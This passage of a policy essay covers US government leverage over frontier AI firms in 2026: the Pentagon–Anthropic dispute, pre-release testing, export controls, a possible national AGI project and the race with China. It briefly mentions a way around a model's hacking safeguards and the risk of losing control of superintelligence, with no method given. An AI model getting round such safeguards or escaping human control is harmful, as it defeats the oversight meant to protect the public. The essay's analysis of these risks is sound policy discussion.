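The other concern is dependence. The companies have mostly contributed the use of their own products, and *Genesis Mission's Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions* (Host, 2026) describes an arrangement in which they contribute now in the hope of revenue later. This is cheap for the government in the short run, but a laboratory that builds its agents and habits around one company's model may find it expensive to leave, which would give the company bargaining power when the free access ends. Kratsios complains about the same problem with scientific instruments, whose makers use proprietary data formats to tie researchers to their equipment.

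The administration's best answer is a set of open models. In July 2026 the department and Arcee, an American AI company, announced Genesis-Science-1, a model for scientific research. Its weights and a technical report will be public, so a laboratory could keep using and adapting the model even if Arcee went out of business. In August the department invited other companies and universities to contribute data and models to a family of such models. In a statement from Argonne National Laboratory, Gil called Genesis-Science-1 "answerable to the scientists who do" the laboratories' work.

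Open weights protect the government from losing a model it already has, but don't give it the ability to make the next one. According to Arcee's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026), the company secured the computing power and will train the model. The agency has some of the world's fastest supercomputers, yet it is relying on a small company to find the chips for its flagship model. Kratsios acknowledges that the clusters needed for frontier models cost billions of dollars and that most of the engineers who can run them work at a handful of companies.

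### Could it become the base for an AGI program?

The Genesis Mission doesn't attempt what the commission asked for, though it spares the administration from having to say that it has no Manhattan Project. Its agents might bring AGI somewhat closer, because semiconductors are among its priority fields and software that can run chemistry experiments may also be useful for experiments on AI. But the most capable general-purpose models available to it come from the companies, which would have built them anyway.

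The Genesis Mission has some advantages as a foundation for a later AGI program. The Department of Energy has long experience of running secret work through contractors. Its fact sheet on the platform, *Genesis Mission Infrastructure Team*, describes software for groups of AI agents that will run on open and classified systems, with links to the facilities that maintain nuclear weapons. The department is also writing rules for vetting outside researchers and agreements for sharing models, and it has working relationships with most of the companies a president would need. A new agency would take a year or more to arrange all this. Hawley and Blumenthal chose the same department for their testing program, presumably for similar reasons.

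The Genesis Mission lacks most of what makes frontier AI expensive. To become a Manhattan Project for AGI, it would need researchers who now work at the frontier companies and far more chips, which would probably require either a very large budget or the power to move its orders ahead of everyone else's. It would also have to stop publishing the weights of its models, a policy that is good for science but unsuited to a race because a Chinese laboratory could download them on the first day. Finally, it would have to drop most of its 33 challenges to concentrate on one goal.

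Trump doesn't seem to regard the Genesis Mission as the natural place for a Manhattan Project for AGI, since he put his Super Intelligence Force under the director of national intelligence instead. A later president could decide otherwise without changing much of the executive order, which already calls for computers capable of training large models, but the program would cost enough for Congress to notice. Apart from the spending, the clearest sign of a change in purpose would be a decision by the Department of Energy to train a general-purpose model on its own machines and keep the weights secret.

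## Compulsion without ownership in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Companies join the Genesis Mission by choice, but in early 2026 the Pentagon tried to make Anthropic accept contract terms it had refused. The resulting dispute is the best evidence so far of how much control the government can get over a frontier AI company without owning any of it.

### Two limits in a contract

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The contract required the military to follow Anthropic's usage policy, like any other customer, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* explains. Anthropic loosened its terms for national security work but still barred the Pentagon from using its model, Claude, for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass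 surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes both phrases from a later court opinion. Many other military uses were still allowed. By March, intelligence officials were already using Claude to interpret data and plan operations, TBPN Digest (2026) reported.

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, told his department to add "any lawful use" language to all its AI contracts within 180 days. Anthropic asked for a guarantee that its two prohibitions would remain, and the Pentagon refused. On February 24 Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave him three days to agree, and threatened to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) if he didn't. Anthropic refused on February 26.

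According to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*, the Pentagon rejected any limits set by a private contractor. There is a good practical reason to reject them, since someone has to decide whether a particular mission counts as "autonomous warfare", and a commander can't wait for a supplier's lawyers to do it. Such limits also face the democratic objection that nobody elected Amodei.

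Anthropic had kept the same two limits since it first sold to the military, and the Pentagon had agreed to them. Anthropic's case is strongest where the law offers little protection, because a promise to stay within the law protects people only as far as the law does. Congress hasn't written rules for military AI. An AI model can combine scraps of information about millions of people, which no team of human analysts could do, so surveillance that used to be impractical may now be easy and legal.

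Neither side's position is a good permanent arrangement. The law professor Rozenshtein argues in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026) that Congress should set the rules. He thinks Anthropic would be much more comfortable selling to the military if Congress did.

### What the DPA could force a company to do

Rozenshtein's essay came out the day after Hegseth made his threat. It describes three powers that could apply to an AI company.

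- **Priority orders.** For Claude, these would mean the same service that other customers get, only sooner. They wouldn't have helped Hegseth, because the dispute wasn't about waiting times.
- **Compelled contracts and allocation.** The president can make a company accept a contract, and can "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks national defense requires. Officials used this to ration aluminum and copper during the Korean War. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's appeals court, has found that presidents have barely used the allocation power since.
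- **Information demands.** A separate part of the law lets the government collect information from industry. President Biden used it in 2023 to make AI companies report on their training runs, safety tests and model weights. This power tells officials about a model but doesn't give them the model.

Hegseth was probably threatening to use the second power, which is the broadest and least tested. Whether it would have worked depends on whether the government was asking for an existing product or a new one.

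If the Pentagon demanded Claude without the two contractual limits, the government would argue that this is the same model, with the same weights, on different terms. Anthropic would answer that the limits are part of the service and that it doesn't sell Claude to anyone without them. The regulations help Anthropic a little, because a company may normally reject a priority order from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale. But the Commerce Department can override that rule, and the law's language on allocation is very broad. Rozenshtein thinks this arguably favors the government, though he quotes another lawyer, Charlie Bullock, who doubts that either side has "a slam dunk".

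Forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude would be much harder to defend. A retrained model looks like a new product, and Baker argues that Congress would have said so clearly if it had wanted to make companies supply things they don't ordinarily make. Some federal agencies read the law more broadly, and the government could also point out that the law's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology. But courts have become skeptical of such arguments. Under the major questions doctrine, they want clear words from Congress before letting the executive branch claim a vast new power, and the Supreme Court recently used the doctrine to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs.

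A partial precedent dates from 2015 and 2016, when the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused, finding that Congress had chosen not to give the government that authority. The FBI relied on a much weaker law than the DPA, so the case helps Anthropic only somewhat. Forced retraining would also raise a free speech question that no court has settled. If choosing how a model responds is like editing a newspaper, the government would be making the company express values it rejects.

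The same test applies to the model's weights. Anthropic sells access to a model running on servers and doesn't ordinarily supply copies of it, so on Baker's narrower reading, the DPA couldn't force the company to hand one over. On the broader reading it might, but the copy would be useful for only a few months unless the government could also make Anthropic's staff keep improving it.

A company that received such an order would probably comply under protest and ask a court to suspend it within days, because disobeying carries criminal penalties. The threat can therefore work on a company that doesn't want to take the risk, even if the order would be unlawful, but Anthropic took the risk. The DPA extension in force at the time ran only through September 2026, so any later use of these powers depends on Congress having renewed them.

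### The blacklist and the courts

Hegseth punished Anthropic another way. On February 27, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* describes this as a ban on government contracts for Anthropic and any business that uses its products. The formal restrictions were narrower, covering the military's own use of Claude and contractors' use of it in Pentagon work.

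Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. Sam Altman said OpenAI's agreement also prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. If so, the Pentagon objected less to the limits than to a supplier that insisted on interpreting them. Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms for classified work.

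The two threats against Anthropic contradicted each other, as Rozenshtein pointed out before Hegseth carried out either. A DPA order would have implied that Claude was so essential to national defense that the government had to compel access to it, while the supply-chain label implied that Claude was a danger to the military.

On March 6, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. By then the Pentagon had invoked two different laws, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts, which reached opposite results.

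In March, Judge Rita Lin, a Biden appointee in San Francisco, blocked the measures. According to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*, she called them "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation" because the Pentagon had complained in its own records about the company's hostility in the press. In August she ruled for Anthropic again, finding that the government couldn't "impose sweeping penalties based principally on Anthropic's critique of the Administration's views" (Fortune, 2026).

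The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the other designation, which rests on a 2018 law about security risks in government purchasing. On September 25 it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority found that the Pentagon "had ample support" for concluding that Claude posed a risk covered by the law. Anthropic therefore stayed on the blacklist even though Lin had found half of the legal basis for it unlawful. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* reported that Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, answered one of her rulings by posting that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk".

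On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over every contractor, even one that shows no hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Anthropic also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required.

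Two legal commentators give the petition a fair chance. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points when Congress had itself described the threats it was worried about. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, counts three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings favoring the executive branch, and expects the court to rehear this case too. The petition was still pending when he wrote on November 20.

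If the ruling survives, a defense secretary will have strong leverage over any AI company that keeps its own limits on military use, though less than ownership would give. Anthropic lost the Pentagon and some Pentagon suppliers as customers, but it kept its model, its other customers and its two prohibitions.

The Pentagon has also found the blacklist hard to maintain. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that the Pentagon told contractors to purge Anthropic's products, then within a month told them they could disregard the instruction for now. The newspaper connects the reversal to the military's need for Claude Mythos.

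### Mythos and the talk of nationalization

Anthropic had announced Mythos in April, about six weeks after the Pentagon labeled the company a security risk.

Later that month, *What Happens If America Nationalizes AI?* in *The Atlantic* reported that officials were considering options from closer oversight to nationalization, and that Musk, Altman and Alex Karp of Palantir had all spoken publicly about nationalization in the preceding weeks. It also reported that officials talked more about the DPA after the Mythos announcement, but this came from one anonymous person with knowledge of the discussions and is weak evidence of a plan.

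Money is one obstacle to a full takeover. The Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes. At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, buying out its shareholders alone would cost about seven times as much as a year of Berg and Ho's Manhattan-sized program. Congress would have to approve the buyout, and the researchers could still resign afterward.

Mythos changed what the government wanted from AI companies. In February the Pentagon wanted fewer limits on its own use of a model. After April, officials also wanted to know what new models could do before anyone else had access to them, and then to decide who else would get access.

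### Testing before release

The first steps were voluntary. On May 5 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced that several leading developers had agreed to let it test their models before release, EY notes. Trump was due to sign a broader order on May 21 but abruptly decided not to. The draft allowed a government review of up to 90 days, and tech executives and some of Trump's advisers objected, according to CIO Dive. NOTUS identifies David Sacks as one of those advisers.

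The order Trump signed on June 2 cut the review to 30 days but otherwise changed little. Officials develop a classified set of tests for advanced hacking ability, which the National Security Agency administers, according to Ropes & Gray (2026). The results show which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". The government then asks for up to 30 days of access to those models before release, along with early access for selected operators of critical infrastructure, so they can fix weaknesses before attackers find them.

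The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) emphasizes that the order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, pre-clearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. But ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department showed that it could still stop a model through export controls. It banned foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even for foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own noncitizen employees, Fortune (2026) reported. Because the ban was so broad, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone.

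The government was apparently concerned about a way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for hacking. The law firm Greenberg Traurig reports that Anthropic considered the problem narrow and hadn't received detailed written support for the government's view. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* points out that officials didn't publish the order, so outsiders couldn't judge who was right. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30 in a notice that Anthropic announced and Willison quotes.

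The Fable 5 shutdown was the most direct control the government took over a frontier model in 2026. The government did not need to own shares, win a vote in Congress or issue a Defense Production Act order. The shutdown showed AI companies that the government can suspend their flagship products with little warning, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026). It also makes the testing program look less voluntary, since a company that declines a test knows the Commerce Department has other powers it can use.

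The administration finished the detailed testing framework in August but didn't publish it, CBS News reported in September in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Members of Congress had already attacked the administration's approach as "ad-hoc" (Tucker, 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*). By October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) was calling the result a de facto licensing system. It also listed basic facts the public didn't know, such as which models the system covers and whether companies may still share models with other governments.

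"Licensing" may be too strong a word. The order forbids a license requirement, and there is no public example of officials blocking a release because a company refused a test. But secrecy makes the claim hard to confirm or refute, and a company that expects trouble for refusing will behave much as if it needed a license.

The safety accord of September 29 is even looser. It creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Amodei signed it four days after his company lost to the Pentagon in court.

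### How conservatives divided

The court case split even judges appointed by Republican presidents. Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, ruled for the Pentagon. Karen LeCraft Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, dissented.

Conservative writers who supported Hegseth saw the dispute as a question of who commands the military. In *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, published on the conservative site Legal Insurrection, Eastman (2026) welcomed the ruling, arguing that the Pentagon shouldn't have to rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. This is a sound reason to buy from another supplier but a weaker one for telling contractors what software to use, and it doesn't address Lin's finding that the government was punishing criticism.

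Others worried about the power itself. The conservative columnist Ross Douthat saw the June ban as the start of a new kind of conflict. In a column reprinted in The Straits Times as *American AI dominance is going to create new issues for sovereignty* (2026), he considers a future in which whole economies run on American models and Washington controls the "on-off switch". Dean Ball had similar fears about foreign customers, while Jacob Helberg defended the ban.

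In March, the libertarian economist Tyler Cowen argued against going as far as nationalizing AI. He said that private companies had built the best models and that governments have a poor record with large software projects, so a takeover would give America's competitors the lead. His argument applies less to a government that leaves companies in private hands but can switch off their products.

Republicans had also attacked Biden's use of the DPA as overreach, though he used it only to require reports. Hegseth's threat under the same law went much further. Partisanship probably explains some of the difference, but the two men also had different aims. Biden's reports were meant to make AI safer for the public, whereas Hegseth wanted to stop a weapon supplier from interfering with its customer. A conservative can consistently want the state to be weak as a regulator and strong as a military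 buyer, and the administration's record in 2026 mostly fits that position. The June ban does not fit, which may be why it alarmed people like Douthat who had no stake in Anthropic's contract.

### The record against the two predictions

The table checks the government's record against Aschenbrenner's prediction of a single national project and the rival prediction of soft nationalization.

| Step | By December 2026 | Prediction it would support |
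|---|---|---|
| Leading companies train their best models in one program | No | National project |
| Officials decide when training starts and stops | No | National project |
| Core researchers move to a secure site | No | National project |
| Government restricts who may use a finished model | Yes, for 18 days in June | Soft nationalization |
| Government tests models before release | Yes, formally voluntary | Soft nationalization |
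| Government shuts out a company that refuses its terms | Yes, still in court | Soft nationalization, weakly |
| Companies need permission for large training runs | No | Soft nationalization |
| Researchers at AI companies need security clearances | No general requirement | Soft nationalization |
| Government chooses company directors | No | Soft nationalization |
| Government forces a company to supply a model under the DPA | Threatened, no known order | Either |

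None of the steps specific to a national project has happened. Aschenbrenner can fairly reply that he gave the government until 2028, and that Washington is now about as worried as he expected. But the events of 2026 also suggest that officials may not need his project. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the Pentagon found other suppliers almost immediately. The government got what it wanted without a takeover because it had competing companies to choose from, and merging the leading ones would have removed that choice.

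Soft nationalization describes the year better, although it hasn't yet met its test, which requires several binding controls to be in force at the end of 2028. The only binding control on a frontier model lasted less than three weeks. The blacklist is binding, but it counts only weakly because declining to buy from a company is much weaker than controlling it. Under the thesis, officials would also tighten control to contain a dangerous technology. That fits the June ban and the testing program, but the Anthropic dispute began because the military wanted fewer restrictions on a model.

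All of the government's successful moves concerned who could use finished models or who could test them first. It hasn't tried to decide what a company may train. Requiring permission for large training runs would be a much bigger step than anything in the Anthropic dispute, and the administration publicly opposes it for now. The main uncertainty in this score is the unpublished testing framework. If it lets officials delay a release and companies always comply, the government already has one more working control than the table shows.

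## Whether a government program would be faster, and how China would react

A Manhattan Project for AGI would go further than anything the government did to Anthropic, because officials would decide which models to train. Supporters expect it to produce AGI sooner than the companies would on their own, and therefore before China does. People can roughly check both expectations, whatever their views on big government.

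### How much money would it add?

The Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP, 0.4%, would be about $122 billion a year today. Berg and Ho put NASA at about 0.8% at the height of the Apollo program, or $244 billion. (Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, give about 0.4% for both programs. The difference probably comes from NASA's other work, since Apollo was only part of the agency's budget.)

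These conversions imply a GDP of about $30.5 trillion:

$122 billion ÷ 0.004 = $30.5 trillion

By Kratsios's count, American companies committed more than $400 billion to AI infrastructure in 2025:

$400 billion ÷ $30.5 trillion = 1.3% of GDP

Spending has risen since. Early in 2026, Amazon told investors to expect about $200 billion of capital spending that year, Alphabet $175 to $185 billion, and Meta $115 to $135 billion. Those forecasts total about $490 to $520 billion.

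| Spending | Amount per year | Share of a $30.5 trillion GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, peak year | $122 billion in today's terms | 0.4% |
| NASA at the peak of Apollo | $244 billion in today's terms | 0.8% |
| American companies' AI infrastructure, 2025 | More than $400 billion | 1.3% |
| Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, plans for 2026 | $490 to $520 billion | 1.6% to 1.7% |

The last row overstates AI spending somewhat because it includes Amazon's warehouses and some data centers abroad, but it leaves out Microsoft and every other company. Either way, private firms are already spending a much larger share of the economy than the government spent on the bomb or the moon landing.

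A federal program would need about $500 billion a year just to match the three companies. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, the brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris note that $300 billion was almost 20% of the federal government's discretionary budget. On that basis, $500 billion would be close to a third. Congress sets the discretionary budget each year, and it turned down $1.2 billion for the Genesis Mission.

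AI companies may not need federal help. According to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, growth in computing power, investment, chips and energy can probably continue at its current pace until 2030. Epoch AI thinks a loss of investor confidence is one of the few things that could break the trend. Federal money would therefore matter most after a crash, when it would keep the industry going rather than speed it up.

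### One year faster, or two

Money isn't the only thing a government could contribute. It could also combine the chips that competing companies now use separately. In July 2025 Berg and Ho estimated how large a model a national project could train this way by the end of 2027. They measured size by the number of computing operations used in training, and they assumed plenty of money and political support. Their calculation has three parts:

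- The project spends $244 billion a year for three years, with 80% of it going on hardware.
- Each dollar buys enough chips for 22 billion operations per second, and this figure improves by 30% a year.
- All the chips work on one training run for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, at 40% of their theoretical speed. Using less precise arithmetic doubles the total.

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.69) × 244 billion × 22 billion × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations

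They also made a second estimate by adding up the Nvidia chips that American companies would buy anyway if past growth continued. The total was equivalent to 27 million H100s, a common AI chip at the time, enough for about 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations. They settled on 2 × 10<sup>29</sup>, roughly 10,000 times the computing used for GPT-4, and thought a national project could reach that about two years ahead of the existing trend.

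The two methods produce similar estimates because companies were already on course to spend about $230 billion a year on hardware, nearly as much as the imagined project. So the gain comes largely from pooling the country's AI chips. Berg and Ho calculate that putting them under one organization would multiply the computing power of the largest project by four or five. The computing used in the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year, so pooling alone would put the project about a year ahead of that trend.

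Spending in 2025 and 2026 makes the estimate look less favorable to a federal program. Companies passed Apollo-level spending without one, and a project that started now would be too late for a 2027 deadline. Pooling compute would still help as long as several companies have large clusters, which suggests a gain closer to one year than two.

Even that year is a gain only in computing power, and AGI may need other things too. Berg and Ho point out that a big jump in scale requires test runs first, some of which researchers have to do one after another. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and more work than expected, perhaps partly for this reason. A war over Taiwan, which might prompt the project, would also cut off many of the chips.

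The calculation leaves out the revenue companies would lose through pooling. Most companies use a large share of their chips to answer customers' questions. If the government took nearly all the chips for 100 days, the companies would lose much of the income that pays for their next set. A smaller pool would avoid this but save less time.

### What would slow it down

The Harrises are more sympathetic to a national project than most people who have studied one closely, which makes their list of obstacles more persuasive. They run Gladstone AI, a firm that has advised the government on AI security, and they interviewed more than 100 specialists. Outsiders can't check many of the details, because most of the specialists are anonymous and long passages of the published version are blacked out.

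Berg and Ho's training run would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Energy specialists told the Harrises that large new gas plants take five to seven years to build, but could take just over two if the government removed delays in permits and supplies. Energy Department officials told them in December 2024 that nobody could assemble more than one gigawatt at one site within a couple of years, though people installing gas turbines for data centers thought three to five gigawatts was possible. Faster permits are probably the most useful thing the government could offer, but it could also offer them to private companies, as Wright wants to do.

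On a five-level RAND scale for AI security, level four should stop most operations by the world's best government hackers, and level five should stop even their top-priority ones. An expert who works with the leading labs told the Harrises that reaching level four would take at least a year and a half to two years. Level five would almost certainly require new data centers, because engineers probably can't add the protection to existing ones. One former special forces operator thought he could disable a $2 billion facility for less than $20,000, and the facility's head of security said repairs would take at least six months. The Harrises add that simple, cheap changes would block the cheapest versions of this attack.

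A senior researcher at a leading lab told the Harrises that well over half of researchers at such labs were born abroad, and that many are Chinese citizens. Security officials would want to examine their families, travel and finances. Top Secret clearances take too long for a race, so the Harrises suggest private background checks, which the government would then accept. Strict vetting would exclude some of the project's best researchers, and relaxing it to keep them would give up part of the project's security advantage.

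Most of the energy and security specialists the Harrises interviewed, including some in government, doubted that the government could run frontier AI research day to day. The Harrises propose that it supervise the project and handle security while AI companies' staff do the research.

They doubt that Congress would pay for the whole project before a frightening demonstration of what AI can do, and by then it would be too late to build secure sites. They propose letting private investors keep profits from models that are safe to sell. This is sensible, but investors would then press the project to release models early.

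Merging the labs would also end the competition between them. It would eliminate some duplicated work, and researchers could share methods that companies now hide from each other. But rival labs try different approaches, and each has a reason to move quickly when another gets ahead. If the merged project chose the wrong approach, there would be no American competitor left to reveal the mistake.

A full merger could therefore easily lose more time than the year it gains from pooling. Some of the delays would overlap, since researchers could keep using existing sites while builders worked on secure ones, but until then the project would run without the security that justified it. The Harrises would accept a delay for better security because they think the United States has no real lead to lose while China can steal each advance. Their argument supports a safer program, but it is hard to reconcile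 with a promise that the program would be faster.

A lighter program that helped companies with power, permits and protection against spies, but left them separate, might speed up AGI development a little. Most supporters on the right have this kind of program in mind.

### Why China might sabotage the project

Everyone the Harrises interviewed agreed that the United States couldn't hide a project this large because it would use so much energy. China would know about it from the beginning and would have several ways to respond.

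China's mildest response to an American AGI project would be to delay shipments. Chinese factories make many of the transformers, generators and other parts that American data centers need, and for some parts there is no other supplier. If delivery times grew longer, American buyers might blame ordinary shortages, so China could slow the project without admitting it.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect more forceful responses. Schmidt's warning about hostile countermeasures comes from this paper. His co-authors are Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, who founded Scale AI. All three take the hawks' claim about being first seriously, then consider how it looks to the Chinese government.

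If the United States built superintelligence and kept control of it, it might be able to find China's nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a defense that stops Chinese missiles. China could then no longer rely on its nuclear weapons to deter the United States. If the United States lost control of the system, China would be in danger along with everyone else. Both outcomes threaten China's survival, so China has a strong reason to stop the project before it is finished.

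China could also sabotage an American project, either by quietly hacking a training run to spoil it or by destroying a data center with missiles. Hendrycks and his co-authors call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. No country makes a bid for dominance because each expects its rivals to wreck the attempt. They think the major AI powers are already in this standoff, and they would stabilize it by agreeing on warning steps, putting data centers far from cities, and letting rivals see more of what happens inside them.

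This has a historical basis. In the early 1960s, American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program before it produced a bomb. They decided against it, and China tested one in 1964.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the 2024 proposal less accurately, attributing to the commission a plan for a desert compound where researchers would build superintelligence and win a "strategic monopoly". The commission's short recommendation doesn't mention a compound or a monopoly. The description fits Leopold Aschenbrenner's proposal for a secure national site much better. The difference matters because contracts with several companies would give saboteurs many targets instead of one, and might look less like a bid to rule the world.

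### Would China actually do it?

Doubts about MAIM mostly concern timing. A country can deter a project only if it can tell when the project has become dangerous. Satellites can count missiles, but a data center looks much the same whether it is training a superintelligence or running a shopping site. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) stress that no one can measure a rival's AI well. They also find it hard to imagine either country starting a war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless, especially while many officials regard superintelligence as science fiction.

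They would expect more risk-taking if one side's AI were clearly improving itself very fast. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and either side might take a similar risk to avoid permanent inferiority. So the threat of attack is weak in the early years, when stopping a project would be easiest, and grows only when it may be too late.

Better defenses would make this worse. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other covert sabotage, only missile strikes would remain as a way to stop them. A country that had relied on sabotage would then have to choose between an act of war and doing nothing. The security that the Harrises recommend would make this situation more likely.

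The Harrises agree that China would try sabotage, but they conclude that any American project should work from the first day with teams that disrupt Chinese AI projects. They also think China is just as likely to sabotage private companies that get close to superintelligence. If that is true, leaving AI in private hands doesn't remove the danger. But China would still learn more about American intentions from a public announcement that the government means to win an AI race than from a company's marketing.

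Private companies have talked openly about building superintelligence for years, and there is no public record of China sabotaging one of their training runs. That is some evidence against the stronger version of MAIM. Hendrycks could fairly reply that no company has come close enough to superintelligence yet, or that well-executed sabotage would look like an accident.

### The Manhattan trap

Corin Katzke, who also co-wrote the paper that predicted soft nationalization, and Gideon Futerman make a more general case against racing in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024). They accept for the sake of argument the two beliefs used to justify a race: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act to survive. They then try to show that anyone who holds these beliefs should want to avoid the race.

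A project could avoid a serious risk of war in only three ways. China might not understand what is at stake, but then it wouldn't be racing, and the United States would have less reason to race. The project might stay secret, which is very unlikely at this size. Or China might think it could win, but then the race would be so close that neither country would risk slowing down for safety. Good security would stop China from keeping up through espionage, but it would also give China more reason to attack.

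Winning the race would also be dangerous. A lead is decisive only if AI improves too quickly for rivals to catch up, and that speed would leave researchers the least time to learn how to control it. A system that could defeat China's military could also help the few people who control it overthrow their own government.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, a situation in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does too. They illustrate it with made-up scores, where higher is better:

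| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10 for each | US 0, China 2 |
| **US races** | US 2, China 0 | 1 for each |

If China holds back, the United States gets 10 by holding back and only 2 by racing. If China races, the United States does better to race as well. What it should do depends on *p*, the probability that China holds back:

Holding back: 10*p*

Racing: 2*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*

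With these scores, the United States does better by holding back when 10*p* is greater than 1 + *p*, where *p* is the chance it sees of China holding back too. That holds whenever *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman think inspections could work without being perfect.

The result depends heavily on the value of 2 that the table assigns to racing alone. Suppose American leaders think they can control superintelligence and would use it well, so they score a solo victory at 12. Racing is then worth 12*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 11*p*, which is higher than 10*p* for every value of *p*. The trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side races whatever the other does. Many supporters of a national project probably see victory this way. Katzke and Futerman have good reasons for thinking these supporters are wrong, but describing the game doesn't settle the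 question.

They also concede that a government might rationally race to build superintelligence in some cases. They imagine American leaders who see a 10% chance of losing control if they build it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't. Leaders who put national survival first would build it, even though the 10% risk threatens everyone.

Their reply to people who think China is unaware is also incomplete. A country has no need to race if it is certain its rival isn't racing, but Kuiken wanted an AGI program as insurance because he wasn't certain. However, the program might start the race it is supposed to guard against.

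### Could the two countries check on each other?

Restraint would require a way to detect cheating. Katzke and Futerman are fairly optimistic about this because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centers that satellites can see, and they expect inspectors to be able to tell such a project from ordinary civilian AI. Telling them apart looked more plausible in 2024 than it does now, because the largest data centers belong to companies that sell AI to the public and can use the same chips to serve customers one week and train a new model the next. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that detection would also become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed far fewer chips.

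Hendrycks and colleagues think a treaty would collapse without verification and the threat of force, since militaries want some of the abilities it would ban. The Harrises say no national security professional they spoke to took cooperation with China or Russia seriously, and they cite Russia's violations of the treaty on medium-range missiles and China's nuclear buildup. They would consider an agreement that required no trust, enforced by tamper-proof monitoring inside the chips, but they said in 2025 that this technology was years away.

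Others are more hopeful. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues think joint research on AI safety might succeed even if treaties fail, because it would make the winner of any race less likely to lose control.

### What China is doing now

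As of October 2026, Rendall and colleagues saw no clear public sign that China was trying to reach superintelligence first, and they did not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". This agrees with the commission's own analyst and with Kyle Chan's testimony to Congress. However, Rendall and colleagues also cite an October 2025 NBC News report that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence.

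The Harrises read the evidence differently. Days after OpenAI announced its Stargate data center project in January 2025, the Bank of China announced a trillion yuan of investment in AI. That is about $137 billion at market exchange rates, or $275 billion after adjusting for China's lower prices. DeepSeek reportedly made some employees hand in their passports, and would-be investors had to go through a provincial Communist Party committee. These are good reasons to think that Beijing considers AI strategically important, but they don't show that it has a crash program for AGI. Even at the higher figure, the Bank of China's whole investment is smaller than what American companies committed in 2025 alone.

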